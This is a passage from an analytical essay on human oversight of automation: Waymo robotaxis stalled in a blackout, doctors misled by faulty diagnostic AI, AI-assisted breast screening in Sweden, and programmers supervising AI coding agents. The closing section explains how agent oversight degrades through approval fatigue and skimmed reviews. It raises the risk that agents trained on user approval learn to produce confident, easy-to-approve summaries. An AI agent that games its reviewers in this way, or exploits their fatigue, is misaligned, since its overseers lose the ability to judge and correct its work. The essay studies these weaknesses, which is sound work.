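City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, gave these figures at a March 2026 hearing, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor reached Waymo's leadership almost immediately, she said, but a city cannot rely on its mayor to get each car moved.

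Waymo suspended its service about an hour after the surge began. Its managers told the hearing that they had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Both reasonably explain some delay, but the signals had been failing since noon, so Waymo had five hours to prepare for more failures.

### A backlog or a dead network?

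Waymo blamed a backlog of requests, while others blamed the phone network. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that the cars lost contact with their base when 5G service failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks.

The evidence favours a backlog of requests over lost connections as the main reason cars stopped in junctions. Many cars must still have been connected, because Waymo recorded a surge of requests at about 5 p.m. The company also says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If that function works, a lost connection alone should not leave a car standing in a junction. Waymo also had little reason to invent a backlog, since blaming another company's network would have been less embarrassing.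 Coverage may still have been poor on some streets, which would have slowed each exchange and made the backlog worse.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested two further possibilities. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Smith wrote most of this before Waymo explained what happened. Waymo's account is compatible with the second possibility, because bad sorting can make a queue much longer than a staff shortage alone would.

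Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That description fits the staffing and the late suspension, but engineers had also programmed the cars to wait for an answer, even in a traffic lane.

Smith questions whether a car belongs in Level 4, the industry's category for vehicles that need no human driver within a defined area, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably a better fit, since Level 3 cars rely on a person to take over. Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, when no remote assistant replies. A taxi in a gridlocked city may have nowhere to pull over, so it needs to be able to cross a junction without a reply.

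### How a queue builds up

The real figures are secret, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they clear 140 a minute. If a blackout produces 200 requests a minute for ten minutes, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 600 ÷ 140 minutes, or about four minutes and 17 seconds.

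Small changes have large effects:

| Situation | Cleared per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants, 30 seconds each, 200 requests a minute | 140 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| The same, but each request takes 45 seconds | 93 | 1,067 | 11.4 minutes |
| 100 assistants, 30 seconds each | 200 | 0 | None |
| 70 assistants, but cars send 30% fewer requests | 140 | 0 | None |

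Average staffing figures can obscure this problem. Suppose that 100 requests a minute arrive during the other 50 minutes of the hour. The total for the hour is 7,000 requests, and the 70 assistants could handle 8,400, so the hourly figures would show 17% spare capacity. But after the surge, the queue shrinks by only 40 requests a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear. Half of the hour's requests, 3,500, arrive during the 25 minutes between the start of the surge and the end of the queue, and have to wait. Averaging over a day or a week would make the surge even harder to see.

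Some of the model's assumptions favor the company, namely that requests arrive evenly and that stopped cars cause no new requests. But in San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others. To clear a jam like that, assistants may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

The hypothetical team of 70, taking 30 seconds per request, could have confirmed all 7,000 crossings in 50 minutes. The real crossings were spread over a much longer time, so that team would probably have coped with the blackout. The real team probably had fewer than 70 people free to handle requests from San Francisco, took longer than 30 seconds per request, or also received many requests about other problems, such as blocked lanes. The 70 assistants serve every city where Waymo operates, and only those with the right certificate can take a given request.

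A shared pool of assistants works well when cars need help at different times, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once. In the earlier formula, *q* then depends on how many other cars are requesting help, so even a trained, alert assistant may reach a car too late. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling as its software improves, and plans to adjust staffing to match. If it staffs for average demand, it will have fewer assistants for the next surge.

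Driverless metro lines, which have run for decades in cities such as Lille, Vancouver and Paris, also moved operators from the vehicle to a control room. These controllers supervise a whole line, with far fewer vehicles than Waymo's fleet, and can hold trains at stations to stop a problem from spreading. The trains run on their own tracks, often behind platform doors, so they rarely encounter ambiguous situations. A power cut stops them too, and staff may have to walk passengers out of a tunnel, but a stranded train does not block an ambulance. Metros could do without drivers partly because their builders had removed most of the situations that need a driver's judgement, which Waymo cannot do on a public street.

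### A quick answer that was wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

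The car had already done the right thing, but the assistant wrongly overrode it while the bus was still loading. In the earlier formula, *r* is the chance that an operator makes this kind of error. More staff or faster answers would not have prevented it.

The case also doesn't support the Senate report's emphasis on overseas assistants, because this assistant was in Michigan. The report raises the possibility that the assistant had no US licence, but the staff Waymo identified as lacking one were in the Philippines. It also raises the possibility that latency had made the assistant's information out of date. Latency seems unlikely to explain the answer, because the bus was standing still with its signals on and a normal delay from Michigan is a fraction of a second. The NTSB has not determined the cause. The assistant may have been careless, or the picture may have been unclear. Waymo scores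 assistants on speed as well as accuracy, so this one may also have felt pressed to answer.

The report makes a stronger point when it uses the case to challenge the companies' assurance that their software will reject dangerous advice. Software can reject a suggested path if a cyclist is in it. But here the software had sent an assistant a factual question that it could not answer confidently, so it had less basis for detecting a wrong reply. A second assistant might have caught the error, but consulting two would double the work for that kind of question.

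Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. But Waymo's problem went beyond one assistant. The Austin school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software.

### Asking less often

After the blackout, Waymo changed the software so that it could mark an area as having lost power. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

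This is a better solution than hiring more assistants because it removes a task that people had to do. The cars had crossed dark signals for hours before the surge without notable trouble. Waymo had introduced the confirmation check out of caution when its service was much smaller and a short wait affected few people. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the check caused the jams and that less human involvement would be safer.

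Riggs may be right about dark signals, but that depends on how often assistants stopped cars from making dangerous crossings. If they nearly always told the car to go, the check mostly added delay. If they often prevented a mistake, dropping the check would reduce traffic jams but cause more collisions. Waymo logs every exchange, so it should be able to work this out, but it has not published the figures.

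Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer cars available or bring in more staff if necessary to avoid overload. Bilal Mahmood, one of the San Francisco supervisors who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency. Extra staff would help with unfamiliar problems, which have no software fix yet, but only if they were already trained and could start within minutes.

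Waymo has continued to face unfamiliar problems. On 4 July 2026, its cars contributed to gridlock when more than 100,000 people came to the city for fireworks, which a fix for dark signals could not have prevented. The mayor then asked the state for stricter standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He cited reports that the controls emergency crews use to move the cars by hand had not worked properly.

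### The safety record

The blackout should be weighed against Waymo's strong record on crashes. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars, when driving with nobody behind the wheel, have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An earlier figure, from Waymo's letter to Markey, was 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over the first 127 million driverless miles.

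Waymo made this comparison itself, but it says it leaves the descriptions in its federal crash reports unredacted, which makes them easier for outsiders to check. Crash totals alone can mislead. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

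Remote assistants take seconds to reply, so when a car avoids a sudden collision, the software must almost always have done it without their help. On city streets, the software has therefore replaced the driver in the task where a slow or inattentive person does the most harm. Uber's test car, by contrast, needed someone inside who was ready to take over.

Crash statistics omit some harms, though, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. The record also comes from cars that could call on remote assistants, so it does not show how they would perform without them. Even so, an 82% reduction in injury crashes matters far more than one bad evening, and a city that banned the cars because of the blackout would probably have more people hurt on its roads. It makes more sense to require Waymo to prepare for the next emergency.

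### Freeways and the new rules

Remote assistance works only if the software detects when it needs help. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. If the software mistakenly identifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to request help, and no assistant is watching the car to notice the mistake.

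The problem continued after the recall. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market the same day. The company kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. It said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

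Powers the DMV gained in April allowed it to restrict Waymo to city streets without shutting the company down. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the agency can now limit where a company drives, how fast and with how many cars. Limiting the number of cars would also be a direct way to protect remote staff from overload.

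The same regulations require remote assistants to have training, certification for their tasks and a valid driving licence. An early draft also required each assistant to hold a special permit, but the final version requires one only for people who drive remotely, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV confirmed for California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) that foreign licences count, so Waymo can keep its offices in the Philippines.

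Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know what the car is doing. A company could meet that standard on every ordinary day and still fail it in a blackout, when calls from officials, like requests from cars, can come in faster than staff can answer them. The Assembly's briefing describes no similar limit on how long a car may wait for a remote assistant to respond.

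Companies must also report each "immobilization" to the DMV, including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if the car is in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 long stops on 20 December ended with the car driving on by itself. The definition would exclude all of these, even if the car had blocked a junction for several minutes while waiting for an assistant.

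## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

Accidents and blackouts show how operators failed on a particular day, but rarely how often operators fail. In medicine, researchers can measure this by giving many doctors the same cases, varying the AI's advice, and comparing the doctors' answers with confirmed diagnoses. In these experiments, doctors often missed the AI's errors. Yet in Swedish breast screening, an AI took over most of the second radiologist's work with no sign of harm.

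### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse. Each of the 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Only 11 participants were experienced physicians, while 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and 18 were final-year medical students.

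The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had chosen its answers themselves. These answers were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last block. In that block, the researchers added a further clue by showing each sound with the picture of a different recording.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's errors.

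Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so they accepted a wrong answer 42% of the time. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct answers. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI usually do worse than the AI alone when it is more accurate than they are. In the later blocks participants did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its advice, so they would have done better without it.

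After the experiment, only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

One reason may be that a doctor who makes mistakes will often disagree even with a good AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. The doctor would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 26% of recordings, and with a 60% accurate AI on 44%. In a block of ten, disagreements would rise from two or three to four or five, and participants were not told who had been right. But in the last block, the same doctor would disagree on eight recordings out of ten, which is much harder to overlook.

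### Why judging first did not help

Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice were about equally accurate in every block, so they could still classify the sounds. But their confidence in their first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

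In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the gap could be due to chance. The result is good evidence that judging first doesn't reliably solve the problem, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

Other research suggests that the order does matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was especially strong when a language model's explanation came first. The heart-sound AI gave only a one-word answer, which may have been less persuasive. Judging first may therefore help doctors resist a convincing explanation,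 but it may not help when they doubt what they heard.

The heart-sound experiment took place in a quiet room, without patients or any other medical information to check the AI against. The AI also deteriorated within a single session, always in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the results. A real fault might develop more gradually, leaving more time to notice it, or it might be subtler.

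A hospital could detect such a fault more easily than a single doctor. If an AI is right 96% of the time, the chance of four or more errors in ten cases is less than one in 2,000, so anyone who knew the correct diagnoses would have had strong evidence of a fault from the second block alone. Confirmed diagnoses take time, but a hospital or developer can also watch for sudden changes in how often the AI reports disease. Schlicker and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, since doctors treating patients under time pressure are poorly placed to do it.

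### Do doctors lose skills when AI helps them?

The participants who judged first kept their skill throughout a single session. The best-known evidence that AI can reduce skill over months comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination.

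*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. The doctors then used AI in only some examinations, and the study compared examinations done without it in both periods. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group.

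A fall of that size would matter for patients, because those whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same months. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may have been busier, or less careful when they knew they were working without the new system. Any of these could lower the detection rate without a loss of skill. Statistical adjustment can allow only for differences that researchers have recorded, such as age.

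A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

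| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than at the start. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five found them more often, and two found them about as often.

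The result for experienced doctors is precise enough to compare with the Polish fall. Their odds ratio for detection after AI was 0.93, where 1 means no change, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range. The comparison is rough because one study counted adenomas and the other counted polyps of a certain size.

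Both findings could be correct. The Polish researchers measured unaided performance while doctors were using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian researchers measured it after doctors had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors work without AI again. If so, the Norwegian doctors could have lost some skill in the second phase and recovered it through practice in the third. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, perhaps because they gave it little attention, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

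A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, has a design closer to that of the Polish study. As Pedersen and colleagues describe it, doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after their clinic introduced it, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But the study ran for three years, so the skill doctors gained from ordinary experience could have offset any loss from using AI.

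AI could plausibly weaken this skill. In another study, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps, and doctors who get used to waiting for a mark may search less thoroughly without AI. Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise in a similar way. For colonoscopy, though, the evidence better supports monitoring doctors' unaided performance than firmly claiming that AI makes them worse.

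### Experience, training and wrong advice

Experience is one kind of preparation that helps doctors catch an AI's errors, but it is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

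| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an employer who checked only their everyday accuracy could not have told which radiologists would catch an error. More experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

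*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar finding. In this simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the more senior trainees' odds of being misled were less than a tenth of those of the less senior trainees. The sample was small, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images.

Teaching doctors about AI is quicker than giving them years of practice, but the evidence for it is disappointing. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, who did significantly worse than those who received correct suggestions.

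About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The average effect includes those who never saw its advice, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it does not show that the training was useless, because everyone in the trial had taken the course. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to physicians who had not taken it.

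Training may still help doctors benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well alone. It also cites newer work suggesting that doctors gain more when they have had AI training. A course that taught doctors to use AI more, but not to recognise its mistakes, would increase both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice.

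### Warnings and explanations

General warnings about an AI system's reliability have not worked well. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Such a warning doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to reject.

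Explanations let a doctor check an AI's reasoning, but an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, found that they helped little. Clinicians shown predictions from a deliberately biased AI were 61.7% accurate, and those also shown explanations were 63.9% accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The form of the explanation may matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared how radiologists performed with several explanation formats. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary on the website HealthManagement, reports that step-by-step reasoning gave the best results. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.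 One possible reason is that radiologists can check the claims in step-by-step reasoning against the image, while a list mostly offers names to choose from.

The most encouraging result comes from a warning about individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors inserted by the researchers. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light. The score and light were based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

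The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or very small. Because that group received both kinds of information, the trial cannot separate their effects. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to doubt that a benchmark figure alone would help.

The lights could be less useful in a clinic for two reasons. Researchers wrote the errors, and the three other models may catch planted errors more easily than those a language model makes naturally. Models trained on similar material may also make the same mistake. The light would then stay green over wrong advice, much as the Patriot batteries confirmed each other's false track, and a doctor could be even less likely to question the advice.

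These trials also used far more errors than a doctor would accept from a working product, 12 in 40 in one trial and three in six in another. They cannot show how well a warning would work when it is right about one case in a thousand and the doctor has seen many false alarms. Still, unlike the failed warnings, the successful one told doctors where to look. It gave them information as they made the decision, instead of relying on competence from an earlier course.

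### Replacing the second radiologist in Sweden

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is hard to sustain because many countries are short of breast radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could take over much of the second radiologist's work. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two radiologists or to the new method, which worked like this:

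1. An AI system called Transpara gave each woman's set of images a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unmarked and then switched on the AI's marks around suspicious areas.
4. Radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

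The AI therefore never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. It chose where a second pair of eyes was worth having. In the first 40,000 women who had AI-supported screening, the scores separated the risks sharply:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The main measure of success was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the number of interval cancers. An earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reported the workload and the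 cancers found at screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

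Radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work for every 40,000 women, at 50 readings an hour. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant.

The fall in interval cancers was less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the new method would not produce over 20% more interval cancers than the old one, and the result narrowly met that standard.

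Screening found 76 extra cancers, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening, so finding them early may help the patient. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. It is reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the mildest type of early cancer did not increase. Later screening rounds should settle how much of the increase came from earlier detection, because earlier detection would leave fewer cancers to find.

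Results from Britain and Denmark suggest that the workload savings are not limited to Sweden. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, found 10.4% more cancers with AI and estimated that AI could cut the reading work by up to 31%. It also reports that a Danish region that routinely uses AI has cut this work by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%.

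### What kept the Swedish trial safe

The AI replaced a second radiologist, who adds little in most cases. According to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, a second reading finds only about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. In the Swedish programme, the second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment, which made the second opinion less independent. The trial kept two radiologists for images with a score of 10, where a second opinion was most likely to matter.

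The radiologists did not simply follow the AI. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. If they had recalled every woman with a score of 10, they would have recalled at least 7% of those screened instead of 2%. This differs greatly from the experiments with wrong advice. The Swedish radiologists were reading real images in their daily work, most had years of experience, and they first read the images without the AI's marks.

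When the software failed to score 342 examinations, the clinic sent the images to two radiologists in the usual way. Their job was much easier than that of a driver or pilot who must suddenly take control, because mammograms do not have to be read immediately.

The radiologists also stayed in practice. Before each session they rolled a die, and on a 1, 2 or 3 they read images from the comparison group, so they worked without AI in about half their sessions. The researchers used the die to allocate the work fairly, but it also gave the radiologists the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended for operators of reliable automation.

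### Would it last without the practice?

A clinic that adopts the method has no comparison group, so its radiologists would use AI in every session. If the clinic kept the same number of radiologists, one who used to read 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800. Most of those would have low scores, and a radiologist could read the lowest-scoring group for a year or more without seeing a cancer.

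Lång and colleagues used this low expectation deliberately in the trial. They wanted radiologists to be less suspicious of low-risk images, to avoid false alarms, and more suspicious of high-risk ones. That works well while the scores are right. But if a software update or a new X-ray machine caused the AI to give cancers low scores, those images would each go to one radiologist instead of two, and that radiologist would expect to find nothing. The heart-sound experiment suggests that radiologists might be slow to notice the fault.

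Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could eventually lead to over-reliance. Over the whole MASAI trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI than without it, up from 20% in the first report. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and come to trust it more. The results cover only one round of screening, which is too short to show whether that trust would become excessive.

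Tracking interval cancers would reveal a problem slowly. The trial needed about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to rule out a 20% increase in these cancers, and most clinics are much smaller. Having a second radiologist check a sample of low-scored images would not reveal much either, because only about one in 5,000 contains a cancer. A clinic would learn more quickly by mixing images of known cancers into the ordinary work, some with falsely low scores, and counting how many its radiologists catch. It could also keep some sessions without AI, but it would lose part of the time AI saves.

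None of this makes it safer to have two radiologists read without AI. They missed about a quarter of the cancers, and staff shortages make that method harder to keep up. As long as the AI kept working, only a considerable loss of skill would cancel the gain in sensitivity. Lost skill would do the most damage if the AI failed unnoticed, or if a clinic had to return to reading without it.

Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because the method still needs at least one radiologist to read every examination. The trial let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five. All of them had presumably trained before AI took over most of the second readings. A programme that adopts the method has to plan how newcomers will get those two years of practice when there are 44% fewer readings.

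## People supervising AI software agents

Unlike the AI in Swedish breast screening, which scored images for radiologists who made every decision, an AI agent carries out its own decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million agent actions the company sampled from its customers. Programmers were therefore among the first to supervise agents regularly at work, and most of the evidence comes from them.

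### Three jobs for the supervisor

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the code, edits a few files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The programmer can supervise this work in three ways.

| Job | When | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve single actions | Before each step | The agent waits |
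| Review finished work | Before customers use it | The new code waits |
| Stop or redirect a run | While the agent works | The agent carries on |

A programmer who approves an agent's commands or reviews its finished work is in the loop, while one who watches a run and can stop it is on the loop. Approving a single command requires knowing where it fits into the agent's plan. Reviewing finished work requires the skill to read unfamiliar code and notice what is wrong or missing. Stopping a run requires paying attention even when nothing seems wrong.

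Agents can now attempt work that would take a person days. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year. But by definition an agent fails half the tasks at its horizon, so a person or an automatic check still has to tell good results from bad ones.

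### Less time for each review

In an invented example, agents produce more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. Five programmers each spend four hours a day reviewing code, for a total of 1,200 minutes, and a proper review takes 15 minutes.

| Changes per day | Minutes available for each | Share the team could review properly |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | All |
| 80 | 15 | All |
| 120 | 10 | 67% |
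| 400 | 3 | 20% |

When there are more than 80 changes a day, the team can skim them all or review some properly and let the rest through unreviewed. Skimming raises *q*, the chance of missing an error, for every change, while skipping a change sets its *q* to 1. The backlog for Waymo's assistants was visible because cars stood in the road, but reviewers can clear a backlog by reading faster, and a manager who counts only completed reviews will not notice that they are skimming.

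Programmers who approve an agent's actions one at a time get into the habit of saying yes without reading, because nearly every yes is correct. Engineers call this approval fatigue. If one action in 500 is harmful and a programmer is asked to approve 100 a day, a harmful one comes up about once a working week.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues first that the design of agents makes them hard to supervise. Users must get their work done while guarding against mistakes. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and scatters them across components. Interfaces display what the system generates, which may not be what a person needs to judge it. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. Vendors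 tell users to check the results but give them few means of doing so.

The second part applies Bainbridge's irony to judgement. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate work to an agent get less practice at looking for evidence and comparing options, so they become worse at spotting its errors.

AI agents may create a feedback loop that the control rooms of 1983 did not have. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve work they have barely read, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make the next user's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, without evidence that it has happened.

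The evidence for the whole argument is uneven. Some of it concerns agents. One study they cite, which Passi co-wrote, found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. For approval fatigue, however, they cite a post by Anthropic's engineers, a working paper, an online handbook whose author is unknown, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

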